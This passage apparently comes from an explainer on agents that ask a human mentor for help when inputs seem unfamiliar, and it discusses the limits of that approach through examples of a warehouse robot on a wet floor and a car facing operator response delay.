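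The familiarity test relies on the distance between inputs reflecting what matters for safety. The 2025 paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned from its mentor to drive down a certain aisle, and one day the floor is wet. If its sensors don't register water, the distance to the stored input is zero and the robot drives on without asking. No value of $L$ makes local generalization true here, because two identical inputs require different actions. Adding a sensor that detects water would help, but someone would first have to know that water matters.

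None of the theorems allows for a delay between question and answer. The car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to stop. If a remote operator takes two seconds to respond, the car covers another 40 metres before it starts to brake, so it has to ask at least 65 metres before the obstacle. An agent that asks only when its current state looks unfamiliar may ask too late. The car could slow down while it waits, but that is safe only if nobody is close behind. The designer would then have to supply a safe waiting action for every state in which the agent might ask, which again requires the assumption behind SLUCB-QVI.
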